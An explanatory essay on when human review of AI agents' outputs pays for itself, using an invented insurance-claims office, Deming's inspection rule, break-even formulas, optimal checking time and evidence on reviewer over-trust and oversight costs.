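# Human review of AI agents: when it raises reliability enough to pay for itself and when it is only a cost

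## What human review of an AI agent is and what it costs

Human review of an AI agent means that a person checks the agent's output, or an action it proposes, and can correct or stop it. A firm can have people check all of the output, check some of it, or let the agent operate autonomously, which means its output takes effect without anyone checking it first. Writers disagree about what a firm gives up when it stops checking. Some treat review as a part of production that makes the output worth more, while others treat it as an expense in wages and a source of delay that a less cautious rival will avoid.

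An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which returns one piece of text for each question, an agent runs in a loop, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, give the example of buying tickets for local museums. The agent finds a website, selects a day and pays, so if it selects the wrong day, it carries that mistake to the payment page. The criteria for inclusion in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, require in practice that the system has write access to a computer and can choose its own tools. Write access makes errors more serious, because a wrong payment takes effect at once,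 while a wrong answer on a screen does no harm until somebody relies on it.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that how freely an agent runs depends on its configuration, not its tools. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have kept the same agent and tools but send each action to an automated classifier instead, which blocks those that look destructive or irreversible (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An action that the classifier lets through counts as autonomous operation in the sense used here, because the classifier is not a person.

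### Where people check an agent

*Approval before an action.* The agent pauses, shows the action it plans to take and waits for a person to approve it. This is the only form of review that stops a single bad step before it happens, so it is most useful for steps that nobody can undo. However, the agent sits idle while it waits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the agent continue with any part of the task that does not depend on the action awaiting approval.

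The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what the agent shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. The frequency of requests matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single commands but reject 39% of plans. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness, though Anthropic reads it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that users usually supervise the agent while pursuing a goal of their own.

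In *review of finished work*, the agent runs to the end and a person inspects the result before it goes into use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, and they discussed this form of checking most. One of them read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. The developers said such review takes long because they understand code less well when they did not write it, and because each time the agent repairs a fault they have to read everything again in case the repair changed something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' own company, and the interviews date from July and August 2025, so they describe heavy early users working with tools that are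 now more than a year old.

A person can monitor an agent during a run by watching its log or screen and stepping in when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely did this. The developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they saw an agent go astray, redirecting it often failed, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Monitoring takes little effort per action but occupies a person for as long as the agent runs.

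In a *later audit*, people review the agent's work after its outputs have taken effect, by reading records of what it did. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. By then, the students have read the answers, including any wrong ones. An audit can limit the damage if someone can still reverse the action, and it shows the firm how often the agent errs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use this kind of demonstrated performance to decide when an agent may run with fewer approvals.

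In a study of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. According to the Singapore Consensus, however, people cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long and complex.

### Review as an input and review as a cost

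Review can be seen as an input to production, like materials or skilled labour, that the firm pays for to get a more valuable output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call verification "a primary production technology". They argue that the cost of having a machine do a measurable task falls toward the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. In their account, once plausible output is nearly free, customers pay for output that somebody has checked and will stand behind. This theoretical argument gives a reason why checking could become the scarce part of production, but it doesn't establish whether spending two minutes checking a particular document is worth the cost.

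One view is that review takes time and money without improving the output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that companies with strict human oversight will be "at a significant competitive disadvantage" against companies that hand control to AI systems. It assumes that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people, which would leave a reviewer little to correct, but it does not measure what oversight costs or catches. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, warns that oversight of present-day agents can undermine their main attraction, which is that they work on their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls a human approval step "not a safeguard but a bottleneck" for a system that repairs a software flaw in seconds.

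Some figures suggest that human review slows work considerably. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic sells the product, and teams that adopt a new mode early may differ in other ways, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much the approval prompts had slowed work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) compares two statements about GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI said in its announcement that frontier models finished the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper reports that work with GPT-5 was 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed. Lijo calculates that review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output had passed.

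In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts each ask a model for a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it over after six minutes with both errors still in it. Lijo's "stopwatch" view counts only the time each analyst spends, so the second has saved twenty-eight minutes more. His "ledger" view follows the work until somebody uses it, so it also counts the time others lose to the two wrong figures, which depends on who finds them. Lijo argues for the ledger view, but it does not always favour checking. If whoever finds the errors loses only five minutes to each, skipping the check still saves time overall.

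Checking can also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and decides how hard to verify the result. Each additional unit of effort raises the chance of a good result by less than the one before, and costs more. The worker and the institution have different stakes in the model, so a worker can sensibly check less than the employer would like.

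Both pictures are claims about quantities that a firm can measure. The cost picture is exactly right if the agent makes no errors, if the reviewer never notices its errors, or if an error costs no more after release than before. The input picture is right only if errors are common enough, visible enough to a reviewer and expensive enough to justify the time spent on review.

### The quantities, and a claims office as the example

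Suppose a company processes insurance claims on behalf of insurers. Its agent reads the claim and supporting documents, looks up the policy, decides whether to pay and how much, and enters the decision in the insurer's system. The company can let each decision take effect immediately or have an employee review it first. The figures in this example are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

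| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning | Claims office (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate | Share of the agent's outputs that are wrong before any review | 2% |
| d | Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects | 70% |
| c | Review cost | Reviewer's time and overhead for one output | $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour) |
| R | Repair cost | Cost of correcting an error caught in time | $10 |
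| L | Loss per escaped error | Cost of a wrong output that takes effect because nobody caught it | $200, borne by the company and its client |
| f | False rejection rate | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer stops or changes | 1% |
| K | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of one such mistake by the reviewer | $10 |
| w | Delay cost | Value lost because an output waits for review | None in the basic case |

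Out of 10,000 claims, then, the agent decides 200 wrongly. A reviewer who checks all 10,000 catches 140 of the wrong decisions and misses 60, which become escaped errors. The reviewer also stops 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions and spends about 333 hours on the review.

Each estimate of the loss L should specify whose costs it includes. The $200 here covers what the company and the insurer lose together, such as an overpayment that nobody recovers and the hours spent on the complaint and any later correction. It leaves out the harm to a claimant who needed the money and was wrongly refused. That harm is an external loss, the part of an error's cost that falls on neither the firm nor its paying customers.

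A firm can measure most of these numbers in its own operations. It can time its reviewers to work out the review cost. To estimate the error rate, someone independent can check a sample of the agent's unreviewed outputs and count as wrong any that the task's owner would send back, which is Lijo's definition of a defect. To estimate the catch rate, the firm can plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers find, a method Mitchell and colleagues recommend under the name "canaries". It can measure false rejections by counting the correct outputs in the same stream that reviewers reject. The loss per escaped error is harder to measure because some errors surface months later in another firm's books and some never surface.

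All of these numbers depend on more than the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, so the catch rate depends on how much the firm asks them to check. In the cost model of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the expected harm from one unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because later actions build on earlier mistakes.

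An agent's error rate alone does not determine how much human review a firm needs. Under selective review, people check only the outputs that a rule picks out, such as all claims above a certain sum. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

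For the claims office, review pays only if the agent errs more often than the break-even error rate, at which the losses that review avoids equal what it costs. If it does pay, the company has its own reason to keep reviewers, even if no law requires them. Otherwise it keeps them only for an outside reason, such as a statute or a clause in the insurer's contract, and that reason has to hold even when competitors without reviewers offer insurers a lower price.

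## When checking one output pays for itself

*Out of the Crisis* (1982), a book on quality management by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, gives factories a rule for choosing between checking everything and checking nothing. With a few more terms, the rule also applies to the claims office.

### Deming's inspection rule

A manufacturer buys parts, and a fraction p of them arrive defective. It can inspect every part on arrival or send them all straight to the production line. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives Deming's definitions of the costs. Inspecting one part costs k1. If a defective part gets into the product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k2. Finding a good part to replace a bad one costs k.

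With full inspection, the manufacturer pays k1 to inspect each part and k to replace each bad one, an average of k1 + p·k per part. Without inspection, it pays k2 for repair and k for replacement on each bad part, an average of p·(k2 + k). Both averages include the replacement cost p·k, so inspection is cheaper when p·k2 exceeds k1, that is, when p is greater than k1/k2. Above that rate the manufacturer should inspect every part, and below it none. Inspecting half of them is never the cheapest choice, because each inspection has the same expected gain or loss as long as nothing distinguishes one part from another.

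In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing breaks even when 1% of circuits are defective. Only 0.015% are defective, but the company tests them all and wastes about $0.30 on each, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking breaks even when 0.05% of transactions contain a mistake. The clerks make a mistake in 0.1% of transactions, so checking pays for itself.

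The rule rests on assumptions that suit a factory better than an office. Deming assumes that the manufacturer tests the finished product before it leaves, and that a product with a bad part always fails. The manufacturer therefore pays to repair a missed defect, but the defect never reaches a customer. He also assumes that inspection finds every defect. SPC for Excel teaches the rule with a card game in which clubs count as defective and the inspector catches every club.

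The defect rate also has to be stable. Emmanuel Papadakis stressed in 1985 that the rule fails if the material includes batches made while the process was out of control. In several factory cases he tested, full inspection saved money whenever the rule called for it. Deming hoped that firms would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of Papadakis's cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

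### The net value of reviewing an agent's output

For an agent, compare what one output costs the firm with and without review. If the output takes effect unchecked, the firm loses L whenever it is wrong, which comes to p·L on average. If a person reviews it first, the firm pays the review cost c and loses w to the wait, whatever the reviewer finds. When the output is wrong, the reviewer catches it with probability d and the firm pays R to repair it. Otherwise the error escapes and the firm loses L after all. When the output is right, the reviewer wrongly stops it with probability f, at a cost of K. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net value of review per output:

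net value = p·d·(L − R) − c − w − (1 − p)·f·K

The first term contains everything that review gains. Review gains something only when an error occurs, the reviewer notices it, and repairing it costs less than letting it go. The repair cost R can be large. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who detects an error redoes the whole task by hand. If R is as large as L, catching the error early gains nothing.

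Deming's rule is the special case in which inspectors catch everything, never reject a good part and cause no delay. An undetected bad part costs k2 + k and a detected one costs k, so the difference, L − R, is k2. Real inspectors do worse. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* reports quality engineer Joseph Juran's estimate that inspecting every item is about 87% effective, meaning that inspectors report about 87% of the true defects. In the claims office, reviewers stop 238 of 10,000 decisions. Of these, 98 were right and 140 were wrong, so the reviewers catch 70% of the 200 wrong decisions. Juran's figure comes from manufacturing and is weak evidence about people who read insurance decisions, but it shows that even conventional inspectors miss some defects.

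The last term covers the good work that review spoils. In *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection*, Wheeler (2021) points out that measurement error makes inspectors ship some bad items and reject some good ones. Tightening the limits lets fewer bad items through, but he finds that this is often prohibitively expensive. An office that tells its reviewers to stop anything doubtful faces the same problem, because d and f rise together.

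The review cost c depends heavily on the kind of output. According to Catalini and colleagues, chatbots and image generators found customers early partly because people can check their output intuitively and at negligible cost. Checking costs more as agents take on longer tasks, and for some tasks it costs more than it is worth, even where it is technically possible.

For the claims office, with no delay cost, the first term at an error rate of 2% is 0.02 × 0.7 × $190, or $2.66. Review costs $2 and false rejections cost another $0.10, which leaves a gain of about $0.56 per claim. At an error rate of 1% the first term halves to $1.33 while the costs stay the same, so review loses about $0.77 per claim. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even error rate:

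break-even p = (c + w + f·K) / (d·(L − R) + f·K)

The break-even error rate is $2.10 divided by $133.10, or about 1.6%. Deming's simpler ratio, c/(L − R), gives 1.05%. If a firm's agent erred on 1.3% of claims, using Deming's ratio would lead the firm to keep its reviewers and lose about $0.37 per claim.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives a similar rule. It recommends review when the error rate is above a threshold, which is the error rate left after review plus c/L. For the claims office, c/L is 1%. If 2% of outputs have errors, 0.6% still have them after review, so the threshold is 1.6% and review pays for itself. If 1% have errors, 0.3% still have them after review, so the threshold is 1.3% and review does not pay for itself. The rule leaves out repair,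 delay and the errors that reviewers introduce, though the paper acknowledges that a practical model may need to include the last two.

The $0.56 gain is small. The table changes one quantity at a time from the 2% case to show where review stops paying for itself.

| What changes | Value in the 2% case | Review stops paying at about |
|---|---|---|
| Errors become rare (p) | 2% | 1.6% or less |
| Reviewers miss more (d) | 70% | 55% or less |
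| Errors become cheap or easy to reverse (L) | $200 | $160 or less |
| Each review takes longer (c) | $2.00 | $2.56 or more |
| Waiting costs more (w) | $0 | $0.56 or more |
| Reviewers stop more correct decisions (f) | 1% | 6.7% or more |

The gain disappears if the reviewer either takes 34 seconds longer per claim or catches 11 errors in 20 instead of 14. A firm could easily get either number wrong by that much, so when the error rate is this close to break-even, it can't tell whether review pays for itself without careful measurement.

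Firms usually know least about L. Lijo suggests leaving it open and reporting the cost of an error at which the decision flips. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. At a 1% error rate, the claims office breaks even on review when L is about $310. A manager who can't say whether a wrong decision costs $400 or $900 can still see that review pays, because both figures are above $310.

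An average error rate can also mislead, for the reason Papadakis gave. Suppose the agent errs on 0.5% of claims in normal weeks but on 20% in the weeks after its vendor changes the underlying model. If one claim in twenty falls in those weeks, the average error rate is just under 1.5%, slightly below break-even, so the firm drops review. But in the bad weeks, review would have gained more than $24 per claim. Under Deming's "no inspection," SPC for Excel explains, the firm still inspects enough material to know that the process is under control. For an agent, that means checking a sample of its outputs for as long as it runs. The formula doesn't count what the firm learns from a check, so it understates the value of those samples.

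### Review as an input and as a cost in one formula

Whether review is an input to production or a pure cost depends on the values in this formula. Suppose the agent handles large commercial claims, errs on 5% of them, and loses $2,000 with each escaped error. With the other figures unchanged, review gains about $68 per claim for $2 of a reviewer's time, so it is clearly worth keeping. If the agent instead handles small claims and errs on one in a thousand, review recovers $0.13 per claim, for a net loss of $1.97. If the agent makes no errors, review loses $2.10 per claim, which is the cost of the reviewer's time and of the occasional correct decision that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

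Kulveit and colleagues forecast that companies with strict oversight will lose to companies without it, but they assume that p or d will fall close to zero. Catalini and colleagues expect errors to stay expensive and people to remain able to find them, though at a rising price. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, so the two groups disagree about the future values of p, d, c and L.

These values also affect one another. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers AI output in high-stakes fields, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. As an agent improves, d can therefore fall along with p. The review cost may also rise. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant climbs sharply as errors become rare. They conclude that a rational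 firm may then rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. If they are right, review can stop paying for itself before the error rate falls to the break-even point calculated from today's figures. The fixed d and c used here also leave out the choice of how hard reviewers look.

Some claims that review "pays" use a different comparison. The net-value formula assumes the agent is already in use and measures whether checking its output is worthwhile. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether an agent is worth having when people must check all of its work depends on how the cost of checking compares with the cost of producing the output. Copying fields from a form is slow and checking them is quick, so the tool pays for itself even with full review. In judgement-heavy work, checking a decision takes nearly as long as making it, so the tool doesn't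 pay for itself. A claims office could therefore lose money on review compared with letting the agent run alone, and still save money compared with having employees decide every claim by hand.

### Rare large losses

So far every wrong decision has cost $200. Suppose one claim in 100,000 also has an error that costs $1 million, such as an unrecoverable payment to the wrong account, and that reviewers catch 70% of these, as they do with ordinary errors. The large errors cost an average of $10 per claim, and review avoids $7 of that. The review cost does not rise, because the reviewer is already reading the claim. At an ordinary error rate of 1%, review goes from losing $0.77 per claim to gaining about $6.23. It would pay for itself even if the agent made no ordinary errors.

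In the formula, the gain becomes the sum of p·d·(L − R) over each kind of error, while c and w count only once. Each kind has its own catch rate, and people may find the rare kind harder to spot. Even so, at the 1% error rate in this example, review pays for itself as long as reviewers catch about 8% of the million-dollar errors.

A firm that estimates L from the errors it normally sees will probably misjudge whether review pays for itself. If it audits 10,000 claims at the 1% error rate, it finds about 100 wrong decisions, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is a million-dollar error. The firm then calculates an average loss of $200 and drops review, although the true average, including the rare error, is about $1,200. If the audit does catch a million-dollar error, the calculated average rises above $10,000, more than eight times the true figure.

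Early results can make a mistaken decision to stop review look right. If the office handles 10,000 claims a month and stops reviewing them, it saves about $46,000 in six months, counting only wages and ordinary errors. There is a 55% chance that no large error will have occurred by then, in which case managers would see only the savings. Catalini and colleagues describe this pattern across the economy, in which pressure to automate leads firms to deploy unverified output and hidden risks build up. The firm may also not bear the whole $1 million loss from a large error, which would further reduce the loss it expects from stopping review.

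*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that finding no large errors in the records does not show that the risk of them is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean cases. Lijo applies the same bound to the decision to stop checking. In his example, checking no longer pays for itself below an error rate of 0.85%, and a firm needs 352 error-free audited drafts to show that its model's rate is below that.

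Those sample sizes are manageable for common errors. But for the claims office at 1% ordinary errors, review pays if the million-dollar error occurs more often than about once in 910,000 claims. To rule that out, the office would have to audit about 2.7 million claims without finding one such error. At $2 each, the audits would cost about $5.5 million. At 10,000 claims a month, they would take nearly 23 years, during which the agent would change many times. This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, so the number of cases needed is even higher.

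Because the audit is impractical, the firm has to estimate rare, large losses from other evidence, such as the largest payment its systems allow the agent to make or the losses other companies have suffered. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends putting a money value on losses only where evidence supports it. Otherwise, the firm should sort errors into severity classes and set a separate ceiling for each critical class. The class depends on how the firm uses the output. A wrong date matters little in a search index, but it can be legally critical when it sets a filing deadline. Separate ceilings are necessary because many correct minor fields can outweigh one disastrous error in an average.

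A firm can also stop most of the million-dollar errors without reviewing everything, by having the payment system hold every transfer above $50,000 for a person to approve. The $7 then no longer counts in favour of reading the small claims. Banks already use such a threshold. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, observes that customers expect an online bill payment to go through correctly without human involvement, but somebody who occasionally moves $300,000 from Russia to the United States can expect a person to validate the transfer.

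### Does review always add safety?

Review can do harm even when it is free and instant. With the review cost and the delay in the formula set to zero, review still does harm if the correct decisions it spoils cost more than the errors it catches. In the claims office, that happens when the agent errs on fewer than about one claim in 1,300. If stopping a correct payment costs $100 instead of $10, because a claimant has to wait for money they need, the threshold rises to about one in 134. Above the threshold, a free reviewer makes the office safer. People often defend review by saying that a second pair of eyes can only help, and this is true for many present-day agents but not for all. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* calls a related belief, that people and AI together always do better than either alone, a cornerstone of how organizations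 deploy AI.

Wharton Human AI Research describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who used it did about as well on average as those who didn't. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they overlooked that both judgements often rested on the same information. Making a diagnosis with AI advice is different from approving an agent's finished output, but in both cases a person makes the final decision. Here, the radiologists seem to have discarded much of what the AI got right.

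Results for face recognition are more favourable. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested people who checked whether commercial software had wrongly matched two different faces. Human review significantly reduced these false matches, and even untrained reviewers could detect them. However, when the software ran at its strictest setting, which is meant to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people, the reviewers' detection rate dropped by more than half compared with looser settings. The remaining false matches were fewer but harder to see. If the claims agent's error rate fell from 2% to 1% and the catch rate fell with it from 70% to 35%, review would still stop some wrong decisions, but it would lose about $1.43 per claim instead of $0.77.

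Total harm can also rise while the average output becomes safer. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps to develop them. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

Adding a reviewer may also lead other people to check less. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control but no longer provide it. Suppose the insurer used to spot-check the agent's decisions and caught half of the 200 wrong ones, but stopped when it learned that an employee reviews every claim. If that employee is rushed and catches only 20%, escaped errors rise from 100 to 160. The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens. It recommends that firms test whether their reviewers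 have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to judge independently, and track how often reviewers have been able to change an outcome.

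## How much checking is worth doing, and how much reviewers do

So far, the claims office's reviewer has spent two minutes on every claim and caught 70% of the wrong decisions. In practice, reviewers can vary how long they spend, and they catch fewer errors when they read faster. The firm therefore has to decide how long a check should take, as well as whether to check at all. It also has to get reviewers to spend that long, which is difficult because it rarely sees how carefully they read a claim when the decision turns out to be correct.

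### The best checking time

Lijo treats checking as a search. If an output contains an error, a reviewer who looks at it for V minutes finds the error with probability

d(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. The formula comes from the search theory that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who keeps looking steadily without ever getting a better idea of where the target is.

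Lijo counts every cost in minutes, including the loss L and the repair cost R. The expected cost of one output is then

V + p·d(V)·R + p·(1 − d(V))·L

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It saves p·(L − R)·exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes, which is the chance that this particular minute turns up an error, multiplied by the loss avoided. The saving shrinks as V grows, and the reviewer should stop when it has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives

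V* = κ·ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(L − R)

When an agent's error rate is below p†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, so it is best not to check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes 600 minutes to undo, so p† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to agents of different quality.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 outputs |
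|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

Until the agent is good enough to run unchecked, improving it shortens reviews but does not reduce the errors that remain after them. The reviewer stops when the chance that the output still contains an error has fallen to p†, which depends on κ, L and R but not on the agent. A firm that buys a better agent to reduce complaints therefore gets quicker reviews instead, provided its reviewers adjust sensibly. As the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 92% to 15%, without anyone becoming careless.

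The checking time saved depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes per output. If escaped errors are costly enough that p† is below 0.1%, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% saves another 11.5 minutes, even though accuracy rises by 0.9 points instead of nine.

The firm can let fewer errors through by making them easier to find. If the agent quotes the policy clause behind each decision and κ drops from 5 minutes to 2.5, p† halves and so do the escaped errors. At an error rate of 10%, the best check also gets shorter, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1% it gets longer, from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking was barely worthwhile before and is now clearly worthwhile. In both cases the total cost, including escaped errors, falls.

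Two minutes per claim is too long for the claims office's small claims and far too short for its large ones. The office pays $60 an hour for review, or $1 a minute. If its reviewers catch 70% of errors in two minutes, κ is about 1.7 minutes and p† is about 0.87%. At the 2% error rate, the best check takes 82 seconds, catches 56% of errors, and gains about ten cents a claim more than the two-minute check. At 1%, the best check takes 13 seconds and gains less than two cents, so the office might as well not check. On the large commercial claims, the agent errs 5% of the time and an error costs $2,000. The best check there takes nearly seven minutes and gains $91 a claim, compared with about $68 for the two-minute check. If errors in large claims are harder to find, the check should take longer still.

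### When the escape rate does change with the agent

Lijo's single-author preprint is theoretical and reports no data on human reviewers. The constant escape rate also depends on two assumptions about how people search.

The first is that the reviewer reads for the full planned time even after finding a mistake. Lijo calculates that if the reviewer stops at the first error, the share of outputs with an escaped error rises slightly as the agent improves, from 0.60% when the agent errs 30% of the time to 0.77% when it errs 10% and 0.84% when it errs 2%.

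The second assumption is the shape of the detection curve. A reviewer reading an insurance file may find no errors until they understand the case, and then find them quickly. One of Lijo's alternative curves, 1 − exp(−(V/κ)²), has this shape. With his other figures unchanged, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.3%. Just above that rate, the best check takes 5.6 minutes, and about 0.4% of outputs contain an escaped error. Just below it, the reviewer does not check, and about 1.3% of outputs contain one. A small improvement in the agent at this point therefore more than triples the escaped errors. The firm is no worse off, because it saves the checking time, but its customers see more mistakes.

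Some checks can also be exhaustive. Lijo tested parts of his model on an AI reviewer, which checked nine figures in a financial brief by looking them up one at a time. Looking up all nine caught every planted error, so the escape rate had no floor above zero. In 96% of its reviews, the AI looked up either none of the figures or all nine. This experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but many office checks, such as comparing a form with its source, are also finite.

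### Over-trust

To choose the best checking time, a reviewer has to know the agent's error rate. Suppose the agent errs on 10% of outputs but the reviewer believes it errs on 1%. The reviewer then checks each output for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and the errors that escape review rise from 85 per 10,000 outputs to about 850. A manager who only times the reviews will see them get faster, but each output takes about 33 minutes more in total once the extra escaped errors are counted.

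Lijo calculates that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ·(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, as long as both the true and the believed rate are above p†. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, because the waste is limited to unnecessary checking. A reviewer who is unsure of the rate therefore loses less by assuming that the agent makes more errors than it seems to. The exact loss depends on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that over-trust never slows the work or leaves fewer errors in it, whatever the curve.

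His AI reviewer behaved this way. When he told it that 3% of drafts had errors and the true figure was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when he told it the true rate. Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. Lijo re-reads an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those given the model and a short overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Over-trust would explain the result, but so would low stakes, since a consultant in an experiment loses little by being wrong. Lijo says the published data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

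Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more pessimistic result with a different model. Workers in it divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If they judge the AI accurately, a larger AI system raises their total output. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too quickly, and over a certain range a larger system lowers total output. If they underrate it, they still gain from a larger system, but more slowly. This result is also theoretical, and it depends on people misjudging the AI. As evidence that they do, Qi and Wang cite a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers in the trial expected AI tools from early 2025 to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools and afterwards still believed they had saved time.

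People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that people generally give AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrate their own information. The paper also finds that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. This is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but otherwise reviewers will put less effort into outputs that need careful checking.

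### Proving that checking can stop

Before it stops checking, a firm needs to know that its agent's error rate is below p†, which it can learn only by checking. It needs roughly 3/p† audits without an error, by the same bound that applied to rare large losses. In Lijo's example, that is 352 audits.

Each audit has to be thorough, because a hurried one would count outputs with missed errors as correct. At fifteen minutes each, the 352 audits take 88 hours. The firm needs more audits when errors do more damage. If an escaped error loses the firm 6,000 minutes instead of 600, it needs about 3,600 clean audits. It also needs more when errors are easier to find, because p† is lower. Halving κ doubles the number of audits to about 700.

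An agent good enough to run unchecked will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, comfortably below the threshold, it has about a one in six chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. To pass half the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.2%. A firm that follows the rule will therefore keep reviewers for some time after they stop paying for themselves. This costs little if the reviewers check briefly, but the firm still needs people to do the audits.

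### Paying a reviewer to look

The reviewer in Lijo's model counts all the time lost to a missed error, including time other people lose. But an employee who approves claims for a wage does not lose the $200. If the firm can't see how carefully the employee reads, it has to give them another reason to read carefully.

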